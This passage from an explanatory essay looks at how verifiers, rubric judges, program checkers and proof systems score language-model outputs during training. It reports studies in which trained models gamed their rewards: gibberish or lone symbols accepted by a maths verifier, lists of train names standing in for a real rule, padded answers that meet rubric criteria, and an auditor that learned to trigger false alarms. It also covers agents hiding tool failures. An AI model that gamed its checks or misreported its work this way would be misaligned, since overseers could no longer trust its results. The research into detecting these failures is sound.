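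The fine-tuned verifier's 58.1% is the best score at any point in the run, so it leaves out a more serious problem. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward from this verifier jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model didn't. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the verifier marked as correct. Its benchmark scores then fell, and the training eventually collapsed. Fine-tuning had improved both of the verifier's scores on fixed data, so those scores didn't reveal this weakness.

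### What training does to an error

A test set is a fixed sample of answers, but training changes the answers the verifier checks. Whether this makes an error worse depends on whether the error is random.

Suppose that a verifier accepts every correct answer with probability $q_1$ and every wrong answer with probability $1 - q_0$, whatever the answer looks like. On average, a correct answer then earns

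$$q_1 - (1 - q_0) = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

more than a wrong one. This is Youden's J from the first section. If the verifier is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the advantage of a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.8. Training becomes slower and noisier, but it still favours correct answers.

Now suppose that the verifier accepts one particular kind of wrong answer with probability $a$, and accepts the model's honest attempts with probability $p$. In a simple picture of training, each update multiplies the odds of producing a given kind of answer by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its average reward and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If $o_0$ is the initial odds of the exploit against an honest attempt, the odds after $t$ updates are

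$$o_t = o_0 \, e^{\eta (a - p) t}.$$

The exploit spreads whenever $a$ is greater than $p$. If it starts as one answer in a million and its odds grow by 5% per update, it makes up about 2% of answers after 200 updates, half after 283 and 90% after 328. A fixed test of 8,000 answers would almost certainly contain no examples of it.

Real training methods are more complicated, and they can reward an exploit only if the model happens to produce it. But the formula shows how a reward can look normal for hundreds of updates and then jump. It also suggests that exploits will have the largest advantage on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom succeed.

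Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study two closely related factors, which they call discoverability and exploitability. They plant known biases in a judge and identify when a model in training begins to exploit them. The onset is hard to identify with natural biases because several usually act together.

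The maths experiments show how hard it is to predict which weakness a model will exploit during training. After the collapse, the researchers tested each verifier on 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted gibberish 10.6% of the time, about half the rate of the original DeepSeek model (20.8%). Yet the model being trained exploited the fine-tuned verifier and not the original. A model needs only one reliable exploit, which an average over many attempts can hide.

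Most of the verifiers that reasoned in writing were easy to fool. Some accepted answers that consisted only of a claim to be correct. The two versions of xVerify, which give a verdict without reasoning first, accepted at most 1.1% of attacks of each of the six main kinds. But xVerify had also trained on about 190,000 examples of this task, so these results don't show that verifiers shouldn't reason. The researchers also don't report training a model against xVerify, which would be a harder test than a list of attacks.

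### Passing the check without finding the rule

A checker can compute everything correctly and still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separates them. A simple rule might be that a train heads east if it has a red car. The verifier, a program, applied the proposed rule to the trains and checked whether it gave each train's direction correctly.

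Some models listed the eastbound trains by name. Such a list passes because it gives every train the right direction, but it can't be used to predict the direction of a new train. Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and cars and running the same answer again. The list fails because it uses the old names, while a rule about red cars still works.

The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, sometimes gave such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained without them, never did. The lists were much more common on hard problems, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest, as one would expect if models fall back on a list when they can't find the rule. GPT-5-mini also produced more lists at higher reasoning effort, with none at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

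These models differ in many ways besides the type of reward, so the comparison can't show that the reward was responsible. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same model with the same method and changed only the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap opened midway through training between the share of answers that passed and the share that still passed after the objects were renamed, and it kept growing. With a verifier that renamed the objects before checking, the gap stayed near zero.

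Some answers disguised the list as a general rule by referring to individual cars by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also push models to conceal their behavior. The evidence for this is weak, because an open list passed the verifier just as easily, so disguising it earned no extra reward. The models may instead have been trying to follow the instruction to write a rule.

These results all come from one family of puzzles, but the renaming test should carry over to other tasks where names don't matter, including most of the objectives in the second section. For example, if someone swaps Ana's and Ben's names throughout a problem, a sound method for dividing the goods should swap their shares too.

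### A lenient judge during training

Developers also train models on open-ended questions, where no program can check the whole answer. They often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A language model verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. Few of these criteria are formal objectives, but many combine several conditions, as formal objectives do.

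Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. They compared the verifiers' judgments with those of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5% in each.

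Every 25 rounds, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Verifier | Subject | At the first checkpoint | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

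This measure can rise even if the verifier doesn't get less accurate, because once the model has made the real improvements within its reach, mistakes make up a larger share of what the verifier newly credits. But other results also point to exploitation. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at round 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by round 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed the same growth in wrongly credited criteria when they trained on medical questions with the weak verifier.

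GPT-5.4 helped to sort the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by naming a drug without the required dose limit. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. Training made these mistakes more common, but it created no new kinds and hardly changed the proportions. The proportions were also nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

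A stronger verifier couldn't correct for what the rubric left out, because it could apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so longer answers with more claims tended to score well.

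### An auditor that learned to cause false alarms

An overseer may also train a model by rewarding it for finding other agents' violations, in which case the risky error is a false alarm. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to act as a customer of a simulated flight-booking agent. This auditor earned a reward when the agent broke one of 20 policies. During training, programs checked 16 of the policies, and a language model judge helped check the other four.

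Two of the researchers then labelled 208 of the judge's cases themselves. They disagreed about only one, which leaves 207 for comparison:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 159 cases, or 77%, while the people flagged 42, or 20%. It caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct. It was right 40% of the time, whereas always reporting no violation would have been right 80% of the time. When the researchers reran the judge on 50 conversations, more than 90% of the labels agreed, so random variation can account for only a small part of its errors.

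One of the four policies requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before it books, holds, changes or cancels anything. None of the judge's flags for this policy in the labelled sample was correct. During training, the number of flags rose from 133 to 302. A program that looks for an actual change without prior confirmation found no violation in any of the flagged cases.

The agent rarely changed anything. In the evaluation of the final auditor, the agent made 461 searches and only 9 bookings or holds. The judge had probably noticed that a confirmation was missing without considering whether the agent had done anything that required one. The auditor could therefore earn reward much more easily by producing a conversation with no confirmation in it, which could trigger a false alarm, than by leading the agent to make an unconfirmed booking.

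The rise occurred with GRPO, a training method that gives more weight to attempts that score well above the others in their group, but not with DPO, which uses only the best and worst attempts in each group. Training with both methods progressed to the same maximum conversation length, so longer conversations alone don't explain the difference.

The false alarms had little effect on the main result because Mishra and colleagues counted how many different policies the auditor caught the agent breaking. A count of all flags would have been much more misleading. When programs replaced the judge, the best auditors' count dropped from 12 to 11 of the 20 policies, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Some of these programs search for fixed word patterns, so they can miss a violation that the agent phrases differently.

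### Random errors, systematic errors and errors that grow

The experiments suggest that an error's effect depends on whether a model in training can earn more by causing it:

| Error | Type | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes when the judge sees the same answer again | Random | Slows learning without favouring wrong answers |
| The checker rejects correct answers in an unusual form | Systematic | Gives no reward for these answers, and may affect more of them as models take on harder problems |
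| The checker accepts a particular kind of wrong answer | Systematic | Grows if the model finds it and it pays better than honest work |
| The criterion leaves out something that matters | Systematic | Grows in the same way, even if the checker applies the criterion perfectly |

For an auditor, a false alarm belongs in the third row, because it is the mistake that earns the reward.

The failure in the second row does less harm than the one in the third, but it still does some. A model can learn to write answers in the form the rules require, which is usually harmless. But if a correct answer has no simple form, the model gets no reward for solving the problem, so it learns little from some of the hardest examples.

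Mishra and colleagues mention that one could correct the reward for the judge's measured error rates. This suits random errors, whose rates stay the same during training. But if the model is learning to cause an error, that error soon becomes more frequent than it was when measured at the start, so the correction will be too small.

A developer can look for systematic errors in a verifier before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many varied inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. The paper gives the example of a verifier that runs only the tests the model can see, and so can reward incorrect code. Fuzzing can't reveal a missing requirement unless the person running it has thought of that requirement.

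During training, the usual warning sign is a growing gap between the reward and a second assessment that doesn't affect it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model's answers every 20 steps, and tracks how many criteria the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. It proposes varying the rubric to reduce this gap. The stronger judge has to be right where the training judge is wrong, which is less likely if the two share a weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong verifiers failed in the same ways, though at very different rates.

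The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The model in training writes answers with access to the rubric, and they measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking or began to grow again within 100 rounds of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward continued to rise. This method can show when to stop training against a lenient verifier, but it can't detect a requirement that is missing from the rubric.

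## Does it help to have the model write the check and a machine run it?

A judge asked whether Ana and Ben's division is Pareto optimal can compare the sixteen divisions in words. Or it can write a few lines of code that compare them and have a computer run the code. The computer won't lose its place or stop early, but its answer is only as good as the condition in the code, and a language model wrote that condition. Researchers have divided the work between model and machine in three main ways:

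| The model's part | The machine's part | What the machine can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Write a checking program | Run it on each output | Whether the program tests the right thing |
| Extract facts from a record and write rules about them | Work out whether the facts satisfy the rules | Whether the facts match the record and the rules match the request |
| Propose an answer and a proof | Check every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement means what the question meant |

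### The model writes a program

PAJAMA is a system that replaces a judge's verdicts with code. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-4o to write its method for grading a reply as a Python function, and collected 52 of these programs covering six criteria, including readability and relevance. Each program scores both replies in a pair. A statistical method then estimates how reliable each program is and combines their preferences. A small model, Gemma 2B, learns from the combined preferences to compare replies itself.

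Writing the programs cost about five cents, while having a language model label one of the three training sets would cost an estimated \$133 to \$300. But the small model did worse in 9 of 11 comparisons when it learned from the programs instead of a language model's verdicts. On reasoning questions, its accuracy was 21 to 28 percentage points lower. The programs led to better results in the other two comparisons, both on a set of difficult chats, by 57% to 49% and by 41% to 38%. Guessing would score 50% on those chats.

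The programs' criteria help explain this. One program counts words such as "therefore" and "however" and treats a higher count as a sign of quality. It can count these words perfectly, but a bad argument may also contain many of them.

Code made the verdicts more consistent. When the order of the two replies was swapped, PAJAMA's consistency was 86%, compared with 27% to 58% for four language model judges. Each program scores a reply without seeing the other one, so one might expect 100% consistency. Ties may explain the difference, because the published formula treats a tie as a preference for whichever reply comes second.

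Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, use programs for the narrower task of grading how well a document answers a search query. Their system, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each query. For a query about when the Salvation Army was founded, each program checks whether the document is about the organisation, whether it gives a date, and whether most of it deals with the question. A fixed formula outside the generated code turns each program's results into a grade, and the system averages the three grades and rounds down.

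The researchers compared these grades with those of trained human assessors on seven collections of documents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, graded the same documents. In a second version, the judge and the model that wrote the programs each saw 16 human grades for the query.

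| Collection | Programs | Judge | Programs with 16 grades | Judge with 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Passages, 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Passages, 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04 (long documents) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TREC-COVID (long documents) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

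The programs roughly matched the judge on most of the short passages but did worse than it on long documents. The 16 examples helped the programs more than they helped the judge in every collection except Robust04, where neither changed much. Many of the judge's figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

Writing the programs costs \$0.17 to \$0.49 per query, and running them costs almost nothing. They become cheaper than the judge at about 200 to 350 documents, so they save money only when the same check is reused that many times.

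The programs and Sonnet made different kinds of mistakes. For the query "what is cold bridging", all the programs searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage explained how heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that isn't insulation, but used none of these phrases, so the programs gave it the lowest grade. Sonnet correctly judged it relevant. For "what is the name of a baby nurse", Sonnet gave credit to a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", and the programs correctly gave none.

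Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways to correct the programs using their known errors, and none improved agreement on new passages. Vasileva's bugs, described in the previous section, were easier to fix because the constraints were exact, so a correct repair worked for every response. Relevance has no exact rule, so a repair that fixes known errors may not work on new passages. The quality of the model writing the programs also mattered, as agreement was significantly lower when the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote them.

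Both systems grade loose criteria, so their programs have to rely on words that usually appear in good answers. A program that checks a timetable doesn't need such cues. The desktop verifiers that a coding agent wrote for Wei and colleagues are more like a timetable checker, and they agreed with people more often than a language model judge did.

### Can models state the constraints correctly?

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 problems each in calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles, all with exact constraints. The models either solved a problem directly or wrote a program to solve it. The programs used ordinary Python or Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. If a program crashed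 or found no solution, the model could revise it up to five times.

Models did worse when they wrote a program than when they solved the problem directly in 15 or 16 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type (the paper gives both figures). The four reasoning models did worse with programs in 12 of their 16 combinations, and the two older-style models in 4 of their 8. Earlier studies found that programs clearly helped, but most of those studies predate reasoning models, which are much better at solving problems in words.

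Models that wrote programs also did worse on problems with more constraints. In 10 of 12 combinations, the success rate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the rate on the fifth with the fewest. This happened even though a formaliser only has to state each constraint once, however many possible solutions there are.

To find out why, the researchers examined 80 failures by hand. Most came from wrongly defined constraints, such as treating a start time as an end time. This accounted for 95% of Qwen3's errors. Some programs contained no constraints. They ran without errors but only printed an answer the model had already worked out in its reasoning, without checking it.

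These models had to find solutions, which is harder than checking them because a checker needs the constraints but no search. But most of the errors were in the constraints, and a checker would have the same errors. They would also be harder to notice. When a solver finds no plan for a problem that should have one, the programmer knows something is wrong, but a checker that wrongly rejects a plan appears to be working correctly.

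Constraints are easy to get wrong, as one of the trip problems shows. The trip must last seven days, with four in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, which adds up to nine. A travel day counts for both cities, so the plan can put Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6, and Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The problem never states this rule, which is only implied by a sample itinerary in the prompt. A checker that allowed one city per day would reject every correct plan.

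### Judges that decide what to run

A judge with tools writes code for the case and then reads the result. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence or run targeted checks before giving a verdict. Code execution and search were the most common tools among the 34 tool-using judges it classified.

Judges that use tools showed no uniform advantage over judges that reason without them on three benchmarks where a judge picks the better of two replies. The code-running judge that Xu and colleagues trained scored 84% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the best of three reasoning judges without tools. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7%, slightly below two of the three. Two other tool-using judges, VerifiAgent and Themis, scored below all three on every benchmark. The judges are built on different models, which makes the effect of the tools hard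 to isolate. The benchmarks also supply two finished replies, so they do little to measure how well a judge finds missing evidence, which is where tools should help most.

Tools introduce their own errors. You et al. note that a judge may plan to check the wrong claim or misinterpret a tool's output. A bad formalisation at an early step constrains every later step, a problem they call "upstream lock-in".

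### The model extracts facts and a solver combines them

*FormalJudge* describes a system for checking agents' records that limits the model to small questions and leaves the logic to a solver. It has four phases:

1. **Decompose the request.** A language model breaks the user's request into small facts to establish, such as whether a tool returned an error.
2. **Extract the facts.** A program reads values that are already in a structured form, such as prices. A language model answers the remaining questions, each with only the relevant part of the record.
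3. **Write the rules.** A language model writes rules that combine the facts, using Dafny, a programming language designed for proving that programs are correct.
4. **Verify.** Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy all the rules.

In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most \$800 and adds, "If flying, hotel must start on arrival day." The agent books a \$450 flight arriving on 16 March and a \$300 hotel stay starting on 15 March. The total of \$750 is within budget, but the hotel starts a day too early, so the system rejects the booking.

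The researchers compared FormalJudge with other ways of using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a judge. The table shows average accuracy over records from seven agent models, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the record | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Judge reads a version sorted into labelled fields | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
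| Judge writes and runs Python | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

On average, having the model write Python raised the score by 6.5 points over the plain judge, and FormalJudge raised it by 17.7 (the paper's summary gives 16.6). These gains are large, but their meaning depends on how the researchers decided which verdicts were right.

According to the main text, the correct labels were set by a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each of which judged every record three times. The system's score therefore measures how often it agreed with verbal judges, which it was meant to replace, and one of those judges was the model that wrote its rules. If the vote were wrong about one record in ten, a perfect checker would score 90%, and a checker that shared the voters' mistakes could score higher.

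The appendices describe the labels differently. Claude Opus 4.5 alone assigned the VitaBench labels. The Agent-SafetyBench labels came from the benchmark's own annotations, with a vote only on ambiguous cases.

For Deceivers, the labels came from the design of the experiment, which makes them more independent. The researchers gave agents broken tools or irrelevant files, and expected an agent to be deceptive if it then produced a substantial answer without admitting the problem. But one of FormalJudge's main rules is almost identical:

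$$\text{tool error} \;\land\; \text{substantial answer} \;\land\; \lnot\,\text{problem disclosed}.$$

The plain judge was asked only whether the agent was honest or deceptive, so part of the 28-point gain on this benchmark may come from telling the system what counted as deception. Even so, a judge with 7 billion parameters scored over 90% on agents with 72 billion when it used this method. If the definition is right, this result is useful because it suggests that a small model can answer the separate questions well enough.

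### Does a proof add anything to a script?

*FormalJudge* argues that Dafny does better than Python because a script tests specific executions while a proof covers all possible inputs. That advantage matters for claims about all possible inputs, but an agent's record is a single finished case. In the paper's worked example, the Dafny code sets "tool error" to true, "substantial answer" to true and "problem disclosed" to false, then evaluates the rule above. Python's "and" and "not" would give the same answer. The paper's listed settings also have Dafny translate its code into Python for speed.

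The gap more likely comes from how the systems obtain their facts. FormalJudge asks a language model up to 15 separate questions about a Deceivers record. The Python judge has to write a script that decides, for instance, whether an agent disclosed a problem, and code is bad at recognising all the ways an agent can disclose one. A fair comparison would give Dafny and Python the same extracted facts, and for rules like this one their verdicts would be identical.

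Some evidence favours Dafny for giving feedback. Agents on Agent-SafetyBench retried their tasks after reading why they had failed. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds when the feedback included Dafny rules, and was lower with the alternatives, including Python. But the agent had read the rules before each retry, so part of the gain may come from knowing what the check required.

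A solver is more valuable for claims about alternatives that nobody has listed. Let $x_g$ be 1 if Ana gets item $g$ and 0 if Ben does. To test their original division, which gives each of them 5 points, we can ask Z3 for values that satisfy

$$4x_a + 3x_b + 2x_c + x_d \ge 5,$$
$$3(1-x_a) + 4(1-x_b) + (1-x_c) + 2(1-x_d) \ge 5,$$

with at least one of the two strictly greater. The solver finds that giving Ana a and c works, which is the witness against the division. To test the improved division, we replace each 5 with a 6. The solver then reports that no values work, and this covers all sixteen divisions at once. With many more items, a solver can often rule out large groups of alternatives together, although the check is coNP-complete, so some cases will probably defeat any solver.

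Software that must handle every future request also benefits from proof. The Lean project's website describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proves security properties of Cedar, its language for writing access rules. These proofs are about a formal model of Cedar, so the engineers also run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results.

### Translating a rule faithfully

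The date rule in the Paris example contains a mistake that doesn't affect the published verdict. The user asked for the hotel to start *on* the arrival day. The formal version requires check-in to be on *or after* arrival:

| Hotel starts | What the user's rule requires | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Reject | Reject |
| 16 March (arrival day) | Accept | Accept |
| 17 March | Reject | Accept |

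An agent that left the traveller without a room for the first night would pass. Z3 wouldn't detect the error, because it checks only whether the booking satisfies the formula. Replacing "greater than or equal to" with "equal to" would fix the formula.

A translation is faithful if it gives the same verdict as the original rule on every possible record. If $R$ is the rule as the user meant it and $\varphi$ is the code, then

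$$\varphi(x) = R(x) \quad \text{for every possible record } x.$$

A formula that is too weak accepts records it should reject, as here, while a formula that is too strong rejects good records, like a trip checker that allows only one city per day. No program can test this equation directly, since $R$ exists only in the user's words and intentions, but people can test particular records. The most useful records are on either side of a boundary, such as a check-in one day early and one day late. The paper's example includes only the early check-in.

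A solver can help find such records. Suppose two models translate the rule separately, one as "on or after" and the other as "on". Z3 can search for a booking on which the two formulas give different results and return, for example, a check-in on 17 March. A person who has never seen Dafny can then say whether that booking is acceptable. This method fails if both translations contain the same mistake.

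A requirement's meaning can also change between phases. In another example from *FormalJudge*, an agent reads an email that promises a prize, and one requirement is to warn the user about signs of a scam. The decomposition turns this into a rule against clicking a link without a warning. The Dafny version instead forbids *encouraging* the user without a warning. An agent that notices the scam and says nothing would break the original requirement but pass both later versions.

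The extracted facts need the same scrutiny. The paper describes the system as immune to persuasion because the solver doesn't use the agent's explanations, but the model that extracts the facts still reads them. In the email example, that model's evidence that the agent didn't click the link includes the agent's own statement that it wouldn't, even though the list of tool calls is enough to show this. The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to decomposing requests and extracting facts.

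### The model proposes and a proof checker decides

A proof checker can settle claims that no list of facts can, such as that a value is the largest possible. The model may find the proof in any way it likes, because the checker examines every step. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used Lean in this way to train models on maths problems without an answer key:

1. The model in training writes eight answers to a problem, and the most common one becomes the candidate.
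2. An automatic system translates the problem and the candidate into a Lean statement and screens the translation for consistency.
3. A prover searches for a proof, and Lean checks it.
4. If Lean accepts the proof, every answer that matches the candidate earns a reward. If no proof turns up, the candidate earns a small penalty, and the other answers share a signal that favours the more common ones among them.

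One problem asks for the maximum of $xy(72 - 3x - 4y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are positive and $3x + 4y < 72$. The candidate, 1152, is correct. A language model judge replaced the expression with a different one, assumed that $x = y$, and went wrong. The Lean proof has two parts. It first gives a witness, $x = 8$ and $y = 6$, for which the value is $48 \times 24 = 1152$. It then shows that nothing exceeds this. The three positive numbers $3x$, $4y$ and $72 - 3x - 4y$ add up to 72, so their product is at most $24^3$, and dividing by 12 gives

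$$xy(72 - 3x - 4y) \le \frac{24^3}{12} = 1152.$$

Across the training problems, the Lean system was more selective than a judge:

| | Precision | Share of correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |
| Lean system | 84.5% | 88.0% |

More than 15% of the answers that passed the Lean check were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the translation and the consistency check rather than to Lean. In such cases, Lean accepts a valid proof of something other than what the problem asked.

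Even in the correct example, the Lean statement says that 1152 is the *least upper bound* of the possible values, while the problem asks for the *maximum*. The two are equal here, but if the problem had asked for the maximum of $3x + 4y$ under the same conditions, the least upper bound would be 72, which no allowed $x$ and $y$ reach. With the same style of translation, Lean could certify 72 as the answer even though no maximum exists.

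A missing proof is much weaker evidence about an answer than a valid one. The prover found proofs for about 30% of correct answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16. If every correct answer had an independent 30% chance of being proved on each attempt, 16 attempts would find proofs for 99.7% of them, so some correct answers must be much harder to translate or prove than others. Precision stayed near 85% however many attempts the prover made.

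The training results show why a system shouldn't treat an unproved answer as probably right. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2% on nine benchmarks when the researchers rewarded the most common answer even after the proof failed, and 43.9% with the full method. It also averaged 43.9% when trained with an answer key, and 41.6% when a language model judge gave the rewards.

Researchers also use Lean for much larger claims. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and had fully formulated its results in Lean.

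When Lean has checked a long proof, a reader doesn't need to follow every step. The reader still has to check that the final theorem and its definitions match the problem as mathematicians understand it, and that the proof adds no assumptions. Experts can write the formal statement carefully. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. JURY-RL has to translate thousands of problems automatically, with no expert reading each statement, so its translations are much more likely to contain mistakes.

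Even a statement written by hand needs a second reader. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion, a user who claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean thanked a reader for pointing out a flaw and admitted to not having fully understood how Lean handles limits on which inputs a function accepts. The user said a rebuilt version proved the hypothesis as a lemma, "not just a def" (a definition), and no longer used added axioms or placeholders for missing proofs.

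## Who decides which criteria go to code and which to a judge?

Before anyone writes a check, someone has to decide whether code can settle the criterion. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a firm must disclose a material conflict of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline with two timestamps and a list of holidays. If the conflict arises on a Thursday and the firm discloses it the following Tuesday, the firm is on time. Deciding whether the conflict is material takes judgment. An adviser's 50 shares in a company she recommends may not matter to a client, but her husband's seat on its board probably would.

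The rule therefore contains two criteria that need different treatment, and there are two ways to get this wrong:

| | Sent to code | Sent to a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Was it within three business days? | Correct | Under-claiming: the firm pays for a model call to compare two dates |
| Was the conflict material? | Over-claiming: the code passes any disclosure that mentions a conflict | Correct |

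Under-claiming shows up on the bill. Over-claiming is harder to notice, because the verdict looks like any other even though nobody assessed the conflict. Suppose a firm runs $N$ checks and sends a share $q$ of them to code. If a share $f$ of those needed judgment, each judge call costs $c$, and each unassessed case loses $L$ on average, the total cost is

$$N(1-q)\,c + N q f L.$$

If half of a million checks go to code and the other half go to a judge at one cent per call, judging costs \$5,000. If 2% of the checks sent to code need judgment, 10,000 cases go unassessed. If one in a hundred of those cases contains a violation that costs \$1,000, the loss is \$100,000.

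This formula leaves out the judge's own mistakes. A judge can miscount the days, so under-claiming can also produce wrong verdicts.

### Can models do the sorting?

Rhodes collected 832 criteria. 200 were clear cases, such as checkable formatting instructions and open-ended writing tasks. Another 231 came from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The rules of one AI agent that handles credit supplied 73, and the other 328 were synthetic. Four models labelled each criterion as checkable by a fixed procedure or requiring judgment.

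The models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 for each pair. On regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The table shows the models' errors, some of them calculated from the published results.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgment criteria sent to code | Regulatory text: checkable criteria sent to a judge | Agent's rules: judgment criteria sent to code |
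|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o and Llama disagreed most on regulatory text. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 criteria checkable and Llama labeled 145, and their labels matched on only 123. But Llama also labeled 39 of GPT-4o's 41 checkable. The two models may rank criteria similarly by how mechanical they are, but use very different thresholds for calling one checkable.

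On the agent's own rules, all four models leaned towards code, and GPT-4o went from the most cautious about choosing code to the least. Rhodes suggests that these rules sound mechanical because they name data fields. The evidence is thin, though, because the last column covers only 24 criteria and the rule set marks 20 of them as needing both code and judgment. Rhodes counted those 20 as judgment. Of the other four, GPT-4o sent three to code and Opus sent one.

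More detailed instructions made the models agree more without making them reliable. After Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples to the prompt, the share of EU AI Act criteria on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across the regulatory text, 71 criteria became unanimous, but the models were right about only 58% of them. Labeling all 71 as checkable would have been right for 75%. When the prompt used eight different but equally correct examples, the models were right about 76% of the newly unanimous criteria.

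### Why agreement with a judge doesn't settle it

Another approach is to write the code first and see whether it works. Rhodes had programs written for 173 criteria from the EU AI Act and compared each program's verdicts with those of a reference judge. If the two always agreed on a set of test cases, the criterion counted as checkable.

This test accepted 43 criteria, of which 34 (79%) were actually checkable. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a program could match it by returning a constant. All 16 happened to be checkable. Of the other 27, 18 (67%) were checkable, hardly better than the 62% among all criteria on which the judge's verdict varied.

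The test fails because it measures whether code can imitate the judge. Suppose a judge calls every conflict above \$10,000 material and every smaller one immaterial. One line of code will match the judge perfectly by copying this shortcut, even though a \$5,000 stake may be material to a particular client.

Repeating the question also fails to identify which criteria need judgment, for a similar reason. Rhodes had a model extract the same facts from a record five times, expecting the answers to vary more when a criterion needed judgment. On the 20 criteria tested, consistency was no better than chance at separating those that needed judgment from those that didn't. For example, deciding whether an agent had given "restructuring advice" takes judgment, but the model gave the same answer all five times.

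### COVER, gate by gate

Rhodes's proposed procedure, COVER, judges a criterion by how its code behaves. It works like this:

1. **Nominate.** Several models label the criterion. Criteria that all of them call checkable go first, and the others get a turn if the budget allows.
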